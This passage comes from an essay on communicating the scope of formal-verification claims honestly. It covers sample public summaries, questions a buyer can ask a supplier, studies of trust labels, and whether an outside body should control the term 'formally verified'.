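> A computer has checked a proof that the library's decompressor restores exactly what its compressor received, for any block of data under 1 GB. This guarantee depends on other software, such as the compiler, working correctly. The proof does not cover opening ZIP files, and in 2026 a tester found that a malicious ZIP file could crash the program. The proof also does not show how much space the library saves or how fast it runs. We can provide test results on both on request.

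A member of the public may read only two sentences:

> A computer has checked a mathematical proof that our compression method gives back your exact data, for files under 1 GB. The proof does not cover the rest of the app, so you still need backups and updates.

The shorter versions give the limit as 1 GB, or a billion bytes, which is slightly below the real one. Rounding down is safe because the theorem covers every smaller size. In general, a summary is safe if the full theorem implies it. The writer can therefore leave out a guarantee, such as the one about every compression level, but not the size limit, because nobody has proved anything about larger files.

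By this test, the public version is barely acceptable. It doesn't mention the compiler or the runtime, so it is accurate only as a claim about the method, not about the program on somebody's phone. Few readers will notice that distinction, but the public version's second sentence gives them practical advice that is right either way. Nobody has tested whether people would understand this wording better than "formally verified".

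The limits also have to be hard to remove. VIPER's designers disclosed that their proof was unfinished, but the press left that out. Somebody could easily quote the goal in mlkem-native's documentation as if it were the result. The developers' goal is evidence that the library "implements the FIPS203 standard and does not leak secrets through timing variations", but the documentation explains only much further down that the proofs about the C code establish neither. "Proved to restore files under 1 GB" is safer than "formally verified" with a footnote, because anyone who shortens the first wording has to delete the limit deliberately.

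### Questions for a buyer

A buyer who can't read a proof can still ask about its scope.

| Question | A poor answer | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly have you proved? | "That the software is correct." | It doesn't say what counts as correct |
| Which parts that we will use have no proof? | "The core is verified." | The fault may be in the code around the core |
| Does the proof cover our version, settings and processor? | "All our releases use the verified code." | They may also use other code, or different settings |
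| What must we do to keep the assumptions true? | "Nothing." | Nearly every proof assumes something about its inputs or surroundings |
| When did all the proofs last run, and did you skip any? | "We finished the proofs last year." | The code may have changed since |
| Which failure would cost us most, and what evidence do you have against it? | "The proof rules out bugs." | The proof may be about some other failure |
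| Who outside your company has read the theorem's statement? | "The computer checked it." | A computer can't check that it is what the buyer wants |

The question about the most damaging failure may be the most useful, because it starts from the buyer's needs rather than from what the supplier managed to prove. A Balancer investor could have asked for evidence that nobody could drain a pool through trades. An accurate answer would have been that neither of Certora's two properties covered this.

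A buyer can also ask the supplier to introduce a mistake into the verified code, such as adding 1 to a result, and run the proofs again. If they still succeed, either the checker skipped them or the specification is too weak to exclude that mistake. The buyer should choose the mistake, with an independent engineer's help if necessary, because the supplier could pick one it knows the proof will catch. This tests only a few mistakes, but it would have exposed an admitted module in libcrux without anyone having to read F*.

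Some honest suppliers will answer "we don't know" to one or two of these questions. That is better than a confident answer that no document supports. The buyer can then pay for more tests or limit its use of the product.

### Do these remedies work?

Long lists of caveats are accurate, but many people won't read them. Carreira reviewed research on security communication and found that information overload and technical jargon were recurring problems. A table with 25 caveats probably causes the same problems. Carreira recommends giving people brief explanations when they need them, adapted to the audience and tested on representative users.

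Publishing the claim in layers helps, with a sentence for everybody, a page for buyers and a full list for engineers. If the list's verification boundary is also in a machine-readable file, a development tool could warn a programmer who calls an unverified function. s2n-bignum's developers plan to write their preconditions as contracts for C code, which could replace some of today's manual checks. Such tools can't check whether the verified property is the right one.

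Short labels persuade people without telling them much. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about a label for audited AI systems. The label significantly increased people's trust in the systems and their willingness to use them, more so in high-stakes cases such as hiring than in low-stakes ones such as price comparison. If "formally verified" has the same effect, it will influence people most in high-stakes cases, where misreading it does the most harm.

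A label with several levels can convey more than a yes or no. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people invented smart fridges and voice assistants that carried a traffic-light label. Higher ratings increased trust in the products, intention to use them and the price people thought reasonable. An earlier study of 102 people, which used the same design for data security and privacy, also found that trust and willingness to pay rose with the rating. Participants responded to the ratings, but this doesn't show that they knew what the levels covered.

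Formal verification would be hard to rate on one scale. SPARK's five levels rank only the strength of the property proved. They don't show how closely the model matches the machine, how much of the product the proof covers or whether anyone reruns the proof. A product could reach the highest level for one small function and have no proofs for anything else. Rating each factor separately would be more accurate, but the label would start to become a long list again.

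Precise wording may also lose sales. In a February 2026 article, Symbolic Software suggested that an honest description of libcrux would mention "portions of our Rust code" and "certain properties", then list the components nobody can verify. It added, "But that does not sell", without giving sales figures. No published experiment has compared a precise claim with a vague one for the same verified product.

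Pfeuffer's results give the worry some support. People rated unlabelled products about the same as those with an intermediate rating, so a supplier that displayed a low rating could look worse than a rival that displayed nothing. If labels are voluntary, the suppliers with the weakest evidence have a reason not to use them. Careful wording is probably less of a commercial risk for Amazon, which gives its library away and earns its money from cloud services, than for a small company that sells verification.

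Expert buyers can reverse this incentive by rejecting vague claims, which gives an advantage to suppliers that can answer all seven questions. This is more likely in defence or cloud computing than in an app store, where few customers would ask those questions.

### Should an outside body control the word?

Scharowski and colleagues found that people strongly preferred independent audits. The Swiss Digital Trust Label, which they used in their study, requires such an audit. A company requests it, outside auditors assess the product against 35 criteria, and a separate committee checks their report. The company must fix any failures before it receives the label, which lasts for three years and requires two further audits in that time.

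Three years is a long time for a proof, since one change to the code can invalidate it. An auditor could instead confirm that the proofs run automatically, that the published record comes from the build, and that the public description matches the record. Such an audit would have caught the contradiction in libcrux's status table, but it might have missed the rounding fault in Balancer, because an auditor who only compares a claim with its evidence doesn't check whether there is a better property to prove.

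Reserving the words "formally verified" for approved products would be harder to justify. Researchers use them for many methods and properties, so a strict definition might exclude a useful, accurately described proof of memory safety, while a loose one would give weak claims official approval. Volunteers and small open-source projects might not be able to pay for the audit, and suppliers that failed it could call their products "mathematically proven" instead. Buyers can also misread a term that an official standard defines, such as EAL7.

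It would be more practical for an outside body to control a certification mark and leave the ordinary words unregulated. To use the mark, a supplier would publish the seven items in a fixed format and let an auditor check them. People could still overestimate what the mark covers, but they could compare two products item by item.

Government departments and large companies can require the seven items in their contracts without waiting for such a body, and can make the supplier responsible for the accuracy of each item. The ministry would have found it much harder to dismiss the VIPER dispute as a question of wording if the contract had stated which levels of the design the machine-checked proof connected.
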